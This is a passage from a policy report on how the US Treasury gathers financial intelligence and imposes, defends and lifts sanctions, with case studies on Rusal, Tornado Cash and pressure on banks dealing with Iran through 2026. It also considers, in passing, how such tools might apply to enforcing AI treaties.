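The check on the monthly requests is less independent. Europol decides whether each request is narrow enough, but it also receives almost half of the programme's leads and so benefits from broad requests. The Commission stressed that Europol must keep the two roles separate. The Treasury also refuses to publish how many messages it receives, arguing that terrorists could use the figures to work out which regions and message types to avoid. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much innocent people's data it holds.

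European authorities sent 508 search requests to the programme in the three years and got back 47,845 leads. The Treasury sent them another 10,884 leads on its own initiative. The Commission credits the programme with supplying missing links in several investigations, including one into an attack in Vienna. But neither side knows how many leads were useful, because European police often fail to tell the Treasury what became of them.

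The agreement allows searches only for terrorism and its financing, so an analyst may not use the data to trace a Russian oil trader or a chip smuggler. A treaty body that wanted to use payment messages to enforce limits on AI would have to negotiate its own agreement. Europe bargained over this one for months, even though the two sides largely shared an interest in fighting terrorism.

### The Treasury's intelligence office

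OIA brings in the third stream, reporting from the CIA and other intelligence agencies, and also produces its own. Its raw reports pass on a piece of information without assessing it, while its finished products combine information from several sources to answer an official's question. In fiscal 2025 the office published 931 raw reports and 911 finished products, according to the Treasury Department's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. In fiscal 2021 it published 317 raw reports and 321 finished products.

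Output has therefore roughly tripled in four years, but these figures do not show whether the reports were good or whether anyone acted on them. In 2004, Levey told the Senate that the best evidence of success was intelligence about how a terrorist group was coping, and warned that judging the Treasury by statistics might give its staff the wrong incentives.

Some data streams are deliberately kept separate. The European agreement requires the Treasury to keep SWIFT data apart from other data, and US law makes suspicious activity reports confidential. People with access to several sources have to connect the information themselves.

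### From one account to a network

Suppose an intelligence report identifies a trading company in Dubai whose bank account has paid for a terrorist group's weapons. An analyst at OIA first looks for other secret reporting on the company and finds the name and telephone number of its manager.

The analyst then searches FinCEN's database for the company, the manager and the number, and finds a suspicious activity report. A New York bank had passed on several payments from the Dubai company to a firm in Hong Kong, and reported them because the amounts were oddly round and the Hong Kong firm did not seem to deal in the goods described. The bank also noted that a second Dubai company, at the same address as the first, had been paying the Hong Kong firm.

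The New York bank could report only on payments it handled. Because the case concerns terrorism, a Treasury analyst can also search the SWIFT data for the original account number. The search may show payments in other currencies between foreign banks, which no American bank handled. Here it shows that the Hong Kong firm sends most of its money to a shipping agent in Turkey within a day of receiving it.

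FinCEN can send all these names to US banks under section 314(a), and one bank finds that the manager has a personal account. FinCEN can also ask its counterparts abroad who opened the accounts in Dubai and Hong Kong. In fiscal 2025 it sent 539 such requests through the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, and received 1,131 from foreign units.

By this stage the analyst has too many names. If payments link an account to 50 others, and each of those to another 50, two steps lead to as many as 2,500 accounts. Most will belong to landlords, telephone companies and ordinary customers, so the analyst looks for stronger connections than a single payment, such as a shared owner or address, or money that leaves as soon as it arrives. The Turkish shipping agent may be part of the network, or it may have carried goods for a customer it knew little about.

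OFAC then decides whether it has enough evidence to list anyone, using a lower standard of proof than a criminal court's. It may hold off on a listing because the FBI would rather keep watching the accounts. OFAC cannot publish the New York bank's suspicious activity report, because federal law forbids anyone to reveal that such a report exists, but the underlying payment records are not confidential in the same way. FinCEN and the bank regulators reminded banks of this distinction in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

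FinCEN has used bank reports in this way on a much larger scale. It searched reports that US institutions filed between February 2024 and July 2025 for signs of Iranian "shadow banking", in which front companies abroad move money for sanctioned Iranian businesses. According to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*, it found 2,027 relevant transactions and about $9 billion in possible flows during 2024. These flows are only "possible" because the analysis began with banks' suspicions rather than proven violations.

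### Who owns the company?

The owner is often the most useful link in such a network. If the same person owns all three trading companies, listing that person also blocks the companies under OFAC's 50 percent rule. But in many US states people can set up a company without telling the state who owns it. Congress tried to close this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to report their real owners to FinCEN. Companies began filing in January 2024.

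In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report, and they need not name any owners who are US persons. In its budget document, the Treasury lists the exemption as an achievement of TFI, which it says cut unnecessary burdens on business to concentrate on riskier foreign firms.

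The exemption covers the companies that a careful evader would choose. Russian and Chinese money and cartel businesses disproportionately use US companies because those companies' owners are hard to trace, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). The foundation, a think tank that generally favours strong sanctions, wants the government to enforce the 2021 act in full. The exemption also limits banks, which had hoped to check their customers' statements against FinCEN's database, according to Sanneh's *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (2026).

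If a Delaware company appears in the network, an analyst must now find a bank that knows who owns it. Banks have to ask for this information when a company opens an account, but in November 2026 FinCEN proposed to relax that duty as well. Banks would no longer have to repeat the check each time an existing business customer opens another account. FinCEN estimates that companies open about 5.5 million accounts a year, according to *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter. Repeating the check probably produces little new information about most customers, but if a company has quietly changed hands, the bank's record could be years out of date.

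Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has also withdrawn a 2020 proposal to collect more data on payments. The proposal would have required banks to record and pass on identifying details for international transfers above $250, instead of $3,000, and extended the rule to cryptocurrency. If Levey's microscope comparison is right, small transfers matter most in terrorist financing.

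A broader proposal would change how regulators judge the banks that supply this information. In April 2026 FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed that banks put more effort into their riskiest customers and less into routine ones, and the Federal Reserve followed with a matching proposal in July. Banks would have to take account of the government's priorities when assessing their risks. In return, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and overlook technical ones. The rules were still proposals in late October.

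The case for the change is that banks file many reports mainly to protect themselves, and that analysts would benefit from fewer, better ones. Even the Foundation for Defense of Democracies agrees that the present system produces too much paperwork and too little intelligence, but it objects to the threshold for action. An Iranian front company needs only one weak point at one bank, even if the rest of the bank's compliance programme works. The foundation cites a Chinese network that allegedly used fake companies to move $92 million through branches of three of the largest US banks in North Carolina, all of which had working compliance programmes. It recommends letting regulators act whenever a bank's programme misses a transaction with a sanctioned party, even if the rest of the programme is sound.

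## How OFAC chooses, lists and removes its targets

An analyst who has followed money from a Dubai trading company to Hong Kong and Turkey, as in the earlier example, has several suspects but has not stopped anyone's payments. OFAC must still choose which suspects to list, and it needs enough evidence to defend each choice in court.

### From a lead to a signature

OFAC's Office of Global Targeting investigates possible targets. Other agencies suggest some, and investigators come across others while working on a case. Evidence only partly decides which targets come first. OFAC officials said that US policy drives the process and that they often meet the Treasury's leaders to review targets, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *TFI's Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024), an audit of decisions made in 2017 and 2018. OFAC summarises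 the candidates in a "target matrix" and rates the likely impact of sanctions as low, moderate or high. It also attends meetings hosted by National Security Council staff, where agencies discuss whether a listing would serve policy and what unintended damage it might do.

When choosing drug traffickers to list under the Kingpin Act of 1999, OFAC also considers whether it has staff to spare and whether a listing would help or hinder police investigations, according to GAO's *Counternarcotics*.

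Once OFAC takes up a case, an investigator gathers evidence and writes an evidentiary memorandum, the central document in the file. The investigator has to connect the target's conduct or status to the criteria in the executive order or statute, and attaches the sources as exhibits. These can be public, such as newspaper articles, or classified, such as intelligence reports. The investigator must also confirm that the evidence concerns this target and not someone else with the same name.

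The terrorism order in the Dubai example covers anyone who gives a listed group money, goods or services. The first company clearly qualifies because it paid for the group's weapons, and OFAC can list its manager for acting on the company's behalf. The Turkish shipping agent is a harder case because the payment records show only that it received money. The investigator still has to find out what it did in return and for whom.

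The investigator needs only "reason to believe" that the target meets the criteria. This is far less than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so OFAC can lawfully list someone whom a jury would acquit. It is also less than civil courts usually require, which is that a claim be more likely true than false.

The file then goes to the Treasury's lawyers, who check that the evidence is sufficient, and to the Justice Department. In drug cases, Justice Department lawyers estimate the risk of a lawsuit and often ask OFAC for clarification or more evidence. OFAC consults the State Department on most designations. Under the Kingpin Act it must consult seven agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, and it lists a target only if all of them agree. Most see only the names and a short summary, because the full file may contain secrets from several sources. They can judge whether a listing would disrupt their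 own work, but usually not whether the case is sound.

Finally, OFAC's director signs a blocking memorandum, although the Treasury Secretary sometimes makes the decision. OFAC adds the name to the SDN list, issues a press release and publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The target gets no warning, because it could move its money, but foreign governments may be told shortly beforehand. In May 2019, after months of planning with the Treasury, Mexico's financial intelligence unit froze the Mexican bank accounts of all 13 people and companies in one cartel case.

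The nine drug cases that GAO reviewed, chosen as illustrations, took between 6 and 38 months. Preparing the evidence alone took between 3 and 31 months. In one case OFAC repeated most of the steps, because when a listing is delayed it may have to check that the evidence is still current. A treaty body that wanted to stop an AI training run lasting a few months could not wait until the run had begun to start this kind of investigation. It would need files on the likely violators in advance.

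OFAC can act faster under the USA PATRIOT Act, which allows it to block property while it is still investigating the owner. The law sets no time limit for the investigation, according to legal analysis cited by The Sentry (2025), an investigative organisation. OFAC can therefore freeze a company's money for years without deciding whether the company belongs on the list.

The inspector general's audit, a rare check on the ordinary process, covered 81 decisions, of which 44 led to a listing, 25 ended without one, and 12 concerned requests for removal. OFAC therefore appears not to list everyone it investigates, though it may have dropped some of those 25 cases for policy reasons rather than weak evidence.

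The auditors found no listing that had gone ahead without formal approval, but the paperwork was poor. Eight of the 44 evidentiary memoranda lacked a section chief's signature, and 14 of the case files lacked the signed blocking memorandum. One file stayed open for almost four years after the listing. OFAC managers said that officials short of time may have given approval orally or by email. These gaps matter because the government relies on the memorandum to defend a listing in court.

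### A list entry and how banks match names

On 23 November 2026, OFAC listed eight people and a number of companies in an action against Iranian "shadow banking". One entry in OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026) is for "FASHKI, Farzad". It gives the name in Persian script, the alternative spelling "Feshki", a date and place of birth, gender, nationality and an Iranian national identity number. The tag "IRAN-EO13902" identifies the executive order behind the listing. The entry also links Fashki to an exchange company and marks dealings with Fashki as a secondary sanctions risk. This entry is much more useful to a bank than the UN's entry for "Big Freddy". For companies, OFAC often gives a registration number, which is harder to change than a name.

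OFAC cannot foresee every way of writing a Persian name in Latin letters, so screening software has to find near matches. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* explains that its free public search page uses two well-known methods. One of them, Jaro-Winkler, measures how many letters two names share. "Fashki" and "Feshki" have five of their six letters in common, in the same order. The basic score is the average of three fractions: the share of letters that match in the first name (5/6), the same share for the second name (5/6), and the share of matching letters that are in the same order (5/5). The average is 0.89. For each opening letter the names share, up to four, the standard formula then adds a tenth of the difference between that score and 1. Only the F counts here, because the second letters differ, so the final score is 0.90.

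The other method, Soundex, turns a name into a short code based on its sound and gives both spellings the same code. OFAC's tool applies these methods to whole names and to their separate parts. OFAC added a third algorithm in January 2021. OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021) explains that only the name field allows for misspelling. A user who mistypes an identity number may find nothing.

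Users of the tool choose the lowest score that counts as a match. A threshold of 95 would not connect "Fashki" with "Feshki" by letters alone, while a much lower one would bring up many unrelated people. Five US banks with large Latin American operations told GAO that most of the possible matches their systems found were false. OFAC advises anyone with a match to check first whether both names belong to the same kind of thing, since a customer who shares a name with a listed ship is a false match.

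### The 50 percent rule

Checking names against OFAC's list cannot find a company that is blocked because of its owners but is not listed itself. OFAC introduced the 50 percent rule for such companies in February 2008. According to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*, it advised informally at the time that a company with several listed owners was not blocked if each held less than half. Three sanctioned partners could therefore keep their company from being blocked by taking a third of the shares each.

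OFAC closed this gap on 13 August 2014 with its *Revised Guidance* (2014) on companies owned by blocked persons. Since then, it has added together the holdings of all blocked owners. In the table, X and Y are blocked persons and A is an unlisted company.

| Who owns the firm | Blocked persons' economic stake | Does the rule block the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 30% and Y owns 25% | 55% | Yes, since August 2014 |
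| X owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of the firm | 25% | Yes |
| X owns 49% of A, and A owns all of the firm | 49% | No |
| X owns 10% and chooses the directors | 10% | No |

In the second and third rows, the rule blocks a firm in which X has a quarter of the economic interest but not one in which X has almost half, because OFAC applies the test separately at each link in the chain. If X owns half of A, then A counts as a blocked person and all of A's shares in the next company count towards the total, but if X owns 49 percent of A, then A is not blocked and none of its shares count.

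A bank that knows a company's owners can therefore apply the rule fairly easily, but an owner willing to sell one percent can avoid it just as easily. Control without ownership does not trigger the general rule, although some programmes, such as the one on Cuba, have broader tests. OFAC tells Americans to be cautious with companies that a blocked person controls or partly owns, because it may list them later. Many executive orders allow it to list a company because a blocked person controls it, but the company is blocked only from the day OFAC acts.

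OFAC has also punished firms that relied too heavily on the ownership test. In 2025 it took action against two US private equity firms, GVA Capital and IPI Partners, for continuing to serve sanctioned investors through people the firms knew were representatives. Both firms had legal opinions that no sanctioned person owned their immediate client, but OFAC rejected those opinions. GVA Capital's penalty was $215 million, about four-fifths of the value of all OFAC's public enforcement actions that year (Carey, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026, *The State of OFAC Sanctions Enforcement in 2025-26*). It can therefore be illegal to deal with a company that is not blocked under the 50 percent rule if a blocked person is using it as a front.

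### Rusal and En+

The hardest test of these rules began on 6 April 2018, when OFAC listed seven Russian businessmen, 12 companies they owned or controlled, and 17 senior officials. They included Oleg Deripaska and several companies associated with him, among them Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminium producers, and its parent company, En+. About ten weeks earlier, in January, the Treasury had named Deripaska in a report to Congress on Russian oligarchs, which OFAC stressed was not a sanctions list, according to the law firm Willkie (2021).

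Blocking a drugstore chain in Colombia had mostly hurt its owners, staff and local customers. Rusal supplied metal to manufacturers in many countries, who had done nothing wrong and could not quickly find another supplier. OFAC issued five general licences for dealings with the listed companies and revised them repeatedly up to 4 June. OFAC had a procedure for predicting the impact of a listing, but the quick revisions suggest it had underestimated how long customers and investors would need to adjust. Sanctions on a large chipmaker or cloud provider could cause similar problems, because many other businesses depend on them.

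OFAC wanted to lift the sanctions on the companies but not those on Deripaska, so it could not simply take the companies off its list. If Deripaska still owned at least half of En+, the 50 percent rule would immediately have blocked the company again, along with any subsidiary in which it held at least half the shares. The Russia orders also let OFAC list companies that a blocked person controls, so En+ had to change how it was run as well as who owned it. OFAC removed En+ from the list in January 2019, after the company agreed to significant restructuring and changes to its corporate governance, according to Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*.

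Deripaska stayed on the list. The settlement shows that sanctions can force a businessman to give up control of a major company. It did not change Russian policy in Ukraine, which had prompted the national emergency on which the sanctions were based.

### Getting off the list

En+ negotiated its way off the list, but any listed person can petition OFAC for removal. OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* gives two main grounds. The first is that there was never a sufficient basis for the listing, for example because OFAC confused two people or a director had already resigned. This argument needs evidence from before the listing. The second is that circumstances have since changed, for example because a company has closed or a person has stopped the conduct that led to the sanctions. If OFAC listed someone under two executive orders, the petitioner has to address both.

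Petitioners can also propose remedies, as En+ did, but a promise alone does not count as a change in circumstances. OFAC advises owners to consult it before selling a company, because the sale could lead to more sanctions or expose the buyer to them.

Until 2026 most petitioners wrote to OFAC by email, and officials replied with questionnaires, sometimes several times. On 29 June 2026 OFAC opened an online Reconsideration Portal that collects the necessary information at the start. Petitioners must provide identity documents, their addresses from the past five years, and their arguments and evidence. The portal simplifies applying but does not change the legal test for removal, as Troutman's *From Designation to Delisting* (2026) points out. People may apply again after a refusal, but OFAC may dismiss a petition that contains no new arguments or evidence.

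OFAC expects about 300 petitions a year through the portal, according to its paperwork filing *Renewal of OMB Authorization No. 1505-0164*. In 2025 it imposed sanctions on more than 1,300 people and organisations. Some who do not petition may have no US assets or business to recover, while others may expect to fail or may be unable to pay a lawyer.

Many removals have little to do with petitions. OFAC took 518 parties off the list when the United States lifted its broad sanctions on Syria in 2025, although it relisted 139 people and organisations tied to the former government under other programmes. A listed person may therefore gain more from a change in US policy than from changing their own behaviour, which weakens the incentive that removal is supposed to provide.

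### Challenges in court

If OFAC refuses a petition, the listed person can sue in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging government decisions. The judge can overturn a listing that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Courts start by presuming that OFAC's decision is valid (Paulsen, Maloney and Thibideau, *Sanctions 2026*, 2026).

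Judges uphold OFAC's factual findings if "substantial evidence" supports them, which means enough for a reasonable person to accept them, even if the judge would have decided differently. This makes OFAC's low standard of proof even easier to meet, because the judge decides only whether a reasonable official could have found reason to believe the allegation, not whether it is true.

Deripaska sued in 2019 and lost. A district judge dismissed the claims in 2021, and the D.C. Circuit (2022), the appeals court in Washington, upheld that decision in an opinion it did not consider important enough to publish. Deripaska had argued that OFAC's press release revealed motives outside the executive orders. The judges replied that an agency may have other, unstated reasons if the ones it gives are sufficient, according to extracts published by WorldECR (2022). Deripaska also objected that OFAC had relied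 on conduct from before one of the orders took effect. The court did not rule on that question because it found enough evidence that he had acted on behalf of Russian officials after that date.

A dispute over the meaning of "property" gave OFAC more trouble. In 2022 it listed Tornado Cash, a service that mixes different people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. Tornado Cash ran on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that operate automatically. Some were "immutable", meaning that nobody, including the people who wrote them, could change or delete them. Six users sued, arguing that these programs were not property and that IEEPA, the main sanctions statute, therefore gave OFAC no power to block them (Morgan Lewis, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2024).

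The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed in November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. It held that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody can own an immutable smart contract. The lower court had given special weight to OFAC's own definition of property. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* reports that the Fifth Circuit held this was a mistake after the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended the practice of deferring to agencies when a statute is unclear.

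The ruling covers only the immutable contracts, because the six users had sued only over those. It does little for most people on the list, whose bank accounts and companies are plainly property. But it suggests that challenges to OFAC's reading of a statute now have a better chance than challenges to its evidence. Sanctions on a published AI model could raise a related question because its developer cannot recall the copies, but OFAC could still block the companies that run them.

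### Secret evidence and fairness

Critics of the system mainly object that it penalizes targets before they have any chance to respond. A listed person can lose access to their money on the day the listing is published and may wait months or years for a decision on a petition. Business partners usually leave, and many foreign governments follow the US lead, as National Law Review notes. The office that investigated and listed the person also hears the petition. The Sentry adds that neither IEEPA nor the USA PATRIOT Act requires OFAC to give listed people an explanation.

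Secret evidence makes a listing even harder to contest. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) upheld one group of listings after reading the classified file in private. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit also relied on a classified file in a case about Russia's metals and mining sector. The public opinions revealed little about that file except that it supported OFAC's decision, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Endorses Broad Reach of US Sanctions Targeting the Russian Metals* (2026). A judge who reads such a file can notice that evidence is missing, but only the listed person may know that a payment had an innocent purpose or that a witness held a grudge.

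OFAC is justified in freezing assets without notice and keeping some evidence secret, because targets warned in advance would often empty their accounts, and publishing an intelligence report could expose its source. These reasons do not justify slow reviews once the money is frozen, or withholding evidence that is not secret.

The Treasury replies that removal is essential to the system. OFAC writes on the portal that sanctions are ultimately meant to change behaviour, and that their effectiveness depends partly on its willingness to take people off the list. It says it does so every year after a rigorous review. Listed people can also ask for a "courtesy document", which identifies unclassified sources behind the decision. OFAC (2026) presented the portal as one of several steps towards greater transparency.

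The courtesy document helps someone whose listing rests on a mistaken newspaper article, but not someone accused in a secret report. When OFAC invited comments on the portal in 2025, one respondent asked it to provide the exhibits from the file at the start of the process and to publish statistics on the outcomes of petitions. OFAC replied that it had added clearer steps and a way to upload documents, but that technology and budget limits had kept it from adopting every suggestion. The improvements it listed did not include the exhibits or the statistics, and without the statistics outsiders cannot check how often petitions succeed.

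## Persuading foreign banks to leave Iran, from 2006 to the 2026 campaign

By 2006 OFAC could do little more to restrict Americans' business with Iran, because President Clinton had banned most US trade and investment there in 1995. But Iran could still sell oil and use banks in Europe, the Gulf and Asia. A bank in Frankfurt could lawfully serve Iranian customers, and an exemption in OFAC's rules let it send dollars for them through New York. Levey, as head of TFI, set out to persuade such banks to give up the business.

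### Visits to the banks

Levey got the idea from the Swiss bank UBS, which decided around the start of 2006 to stop dealing with Iran although no government had ordered it to. The Treasury had also just seen many nervous banks drop North Korean customers after it accused a small Macau bank, Banco Delta Asia, of laundering money for North Korea.

Levey and his colleagues visited dozens of banks and spoke directly to their executives, as well as to the finance ministries that US officials normally dealt with. They described how Iranian state banks asked other banks to remove the Iranian banks' names from payment messages so that screening software in New York would not detect them. They also gave examples of front companies that bought missile parts, and of money sent to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports. A bank that could not tell a disguised payment from a legitimate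 one faced some risk in all its Iranian business. The officials generally left the executives to decide what to do.

Suppose a European bank earned $5 million a year from Iranian customers and $1 billion a year from business that depended on its New York accounts. If it expected trouble over Iran to cost it a year of the $1 billion, the Iranian business was worth keeping only if the yearly chance of trouble was below 0.5 percent. In December 2005 US regulators had already fined the Dutch bank ABN AMRO $80 million, partly over disguised Iranian payments.

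Credit Suisse cut back its Iranian business in 2006, and the German banks Commerzbank and Deutsche Bank did so in 2007. Each departure made the next more likely, because the remaining banks had to handle a larger share of Iran's payments, including the suspicious ones. The visits were probably not the only reason, since UN resolutions also gave banks reason to be cautious from December 2006. Executives rarely explained exactly what had changed their minds.

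The same calculation shows where persuasion fails. A bank with no American business has little to lose.

### From warnings to law

The government tightened the law while the visits continued, which made the officials' warnings more credible.

| Date | US measure | What changed for a foreign bank |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | The Treasury excluded Bank Saderat from the dollar exemption, accusing it of moving money to Hezbollah | It could no longer send dollars through New York for Saderat |
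| January 2007 | OFAC listed Bank Sepah for supporting Iran's missile programme | It risked a listing of its own if it gave Sepah material support |
| November 2008 | OFAC ended the exemption for all Iranian business | It could no longer use New York for most Iranian trade |
| July 2010 | Congress passed the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act | It could lose its US accounts for knowingly handling significant payments for listed Iranian banks |
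| December 2011 | Congress extended the threat to dealings with Iran's central bank | From mid-2012 it could lose its US accounts for handling payments for Iranian oil |

Bankers called the exemption that ended in 2008 the "U-turn" because a payment entered the American banking system from abroad and immediately left. Without it, Iran had to sell more of its oil for euros and other currencies. The 2010 act imposed secondary sanctions, which also applied to banks that handled those payments.

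The Treasury used the act in July 2012 against Bank of Kunlun, which China's state oil company controlled. Kunlun had little American business and kept serving Iran. China could send payments through it while larger Chinese banks avoided dealing with Iran.

The law of December 2011 worked more gradually. A country's banks could keep paying Iran's central bank for oil if the country significantly reduced its purchases, and the State Department reviewed the reductions every 180 days. Japan, India and other buyers therefore had a reason to keep cutting their purchases, and the oil market had time to adjust. From February 2013, another law in effect required banks to hold Iran's oil earnings in the buyer's own country, where Iran could spend them mainly on local goods.

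In 2012, the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, and SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. On the open market, a dollar cost about 11,000 rials in early 2011 and about 35,000 in October 2012.

### How far finance explains the 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Financial pressure influenced Iran's decision to negotiate. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to improve the economy and relations with the West. Under an interim deal that November, Iran received $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money in instalments while it limited its nuclear work.

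Pressure explains the terms less well. While the banks were leaving, Iran's uranium enrichment programme grew from fewer than 200 centrifuges running in the spring of 2006 to about 19,000 installed by late 2013. American negotiators also dropped their demand that Iran stop enriching altogether. Iran might have accepted similar terms earlier if the United States had offered them, but the larger programme had also strengthened its bargaining position.

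The effects of the banking measures are also hard to separate from those of the European oil embargo and Iran's economic mismanagement. The most defensible conclusion is that sanctions made a deal valuable to Iran, and that a deal became possible once the United States narrowed its demands. This fits Biersteker and van Bergeijk's finding that targets comply more readily with limited demands.

### Why the banks did not return

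The United States lifted its nuclear-related secondary sanctions on 16 January 2016, but it could not easily undo the effects of the visits. American banks still could not serve Iran, and the United States did not restore the U-turn exemption. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force with large business interests, remained under sanctions, so a foreign bank that financed an Iranian factory still had to find out whether the Guard secretly owned part of it.

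In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met executives of large European banks in London and encouraged them to take up legitimate Iranian business, but most did not. HSBC had agreed in 2012 to pay $1.9 billion over sanctions and money-laundering failures, and France's BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion over payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

One of the refusals came from Levey himself, by then HSBC's chief legal officer. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that HSBC had no intention of doing any new business involving Iran. He argued that Washington was urging foreign banks to do what it still forbade American banks to do, and had given the foreign banks no assurance about how regulators and prosecutors would later treat them.

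Some smaller banks did return, mostly ones with little American business. But the cautious banks turned out to be right, because President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and had restored the sanctions by November.

The Treasury needed banks to refuse only a small part of their business to cut Iran off, which they could do at once and at little cost. Reconnecting Iran was harder because Kerry needed banks to take a risk lasting for years, and he could not bind prosecutors, New York State's regulator or the next President. An AI agreement that rewarded compliance with renewed access to banks would face the same problem. It would probably need legal protection for banks that return, since official encouragement was not enough in Iran's case.

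### Operation Economic Outcast

The Treasury renewed the pressure on Iran in February 2025, after Trump returned to office. Investigators were most concerned with three of the methods Iranian banks used to get around it. Iran is paid for its oil mainly in Chinese yuan, which exchange houses convert into other currencies, according to VOA's *U.S. Tightens Financial Noose on Iran*. Sanctioned banks also use "rahbar" companies to manage networks of foreign front companies. OFAC acted against the rahbar companies of Bank Melli and Shahr Bank in January 2026, the U.S. Treasury said when announcing later listings. Some money also moved in cryptocurrency.

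The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran struck ships in the Strait of Hormuz to block oil and gas exports from the Gulf, and in April the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports, according to *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working* (Shalal, 2026). On 24 August, with the fighting mostly paused and no settlement in sight, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced Operation Economic Outcast.

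The campaign revived Levey's method but made it more public and threatening. American teams gave foreign governments lists of Iranian activity on their territory and a deadline for ending it. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* states, "If they fail to act, Treasury will act." Bessent cited closing every Bank Melli branch as an example of what he expected.

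On the same day, OFAC listed nearly 60 people, companies and ships, and named five sectors of Iran's economy: digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. It did so under Executive Order 13902, which already covered Iranian finance and oil. OFAC can now list a foreign company for operating in one of the five sectors, without linking it to a weapons programme or to the Revolutionary Guard.

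Iran demanded information from foreign shipowners who wanted safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, but OFAC warned that foreigners who answered such demands risked sanctions, even if they paid nothing.

OFAC also suspended general licences for family remittances, academic exchanges and sport. According to the law firm Debevoise's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), none of these had given the regime meaningful support, and the campaign now targeted ordinary Iranians as well. On 10 September OFAC began refusing applications for specific licences involving Iran by default, except where the law requires a licence or in cases such as danger to life or the environment (OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026)).

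These measures are hard to reconcile with Bessent's own account of good sanctions. In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, a speech to a conference on terrorist financing, he said that sanctions should have defined timelines and change behaviour without punishing populations.

Debevoise noted at the start of September that there were few new sanctions behind the "sweeping rhetoric". The Treasury's later figures partly support this. It listed more than 280 targets in the campaign's first 100 days, out of more than 1,700 since February 2025, or about 16 percent of the listings in about 15 percent of the time. The pace of listings hardly changed, but the Treasury focused more on banks and put more pressure on the governments that supervise them.

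### Which banks the Treasury chose

Four days after the launch, FinCEN proposed to cut off five branches in the United Arab Emirates of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank. It had identified more than 100 possible Iranian front companies that moved about $1.8 billion through the branches between January 2024 and June 2026. FinCEN acted under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the power it had used against Banco Delta Asia. Under the proposal, US banks could not keep correspondent accounts for the branches and would have to take reasonable steps to stop other foreign banks from passing on the branches' payments.

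The public could comment on the proposal until 1 October, but by mid-September a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Treasury sanctions Russia's VTB bank, accuses it of Iran deals*, already described the branches as effectively cut off from dollars. Once the Treasury has publicly called a bank a money-laundering danger, other banks have little reason to wait for a final rule.

In early September OFAC listed Golden Global, a small Turkish investment bank. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime’s Financial Lifelines in Türkiye*, the bank's founders set it up to bring Iranian oil revenue from China to Turkey, where money changers could turn it into cash and gold. The Treasury also accused the bank of handling tens of millions of dollars in transactions for the Quds Force, the Revolutionary Guard's foreign operations branch. Foreign banks that dealt with Golden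 Global now risked secondary sanctions. An analyst quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) called this risk "the real point", because Golden Global was worth only about half a billion dollars.

The United States then sanctioned VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, on 14 September. VTB had opened offices in Iran, exchanged accounts with sanctioned Iranian banks and set up a system for settling trade in rials and roubles, according to Al-Monitor's *US hits major Russian bank VTB with Iran-linked sanctions* (2026). The United States had already excluded VTB from the dollar system in 2022, so the new listing had little further direct effect on it. The listing mattered more as a warning to banks in other countries that still dealt with VTB. The Treasury said it was meeting financial institutions around the world to explain the risk and give them information about Iranian networks, much as Levey had done.

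Bessent named no Chinese bank on 24 August, although some help process Iranian payments. *Bessent expands threat of secondary sanctions on Iran* (Mueller, 2026) pointed out that Trump was due to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, the following month. The administration was also trying to bring down inflation before the November elections. Bessent defended giving everyone a chance to change first, asking, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" He would not rule out action against Chinese banks later.

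These actions put little of the world's banking at risk, because Golden Global was small, VTB had already lost its dollar accounts, and the Banque Misr proposal covered only five branches. In its review of the first 100 days, the Treasury cited action against banking facilitators in Switzerland, Turkey, the Emirates, Russia and the Seychelles, but not China, although OFAC had listed Chinese trading companies and individuals. A large Chinese bank would lose far more from being cut off, which in principle gives the Treasury more leverage over it, but the damage to American companies and markets would make the threat harder to carry out. A state that wanted to punish a major Chinese AI developer through its bank would face the same difficulty.

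### Results by early December

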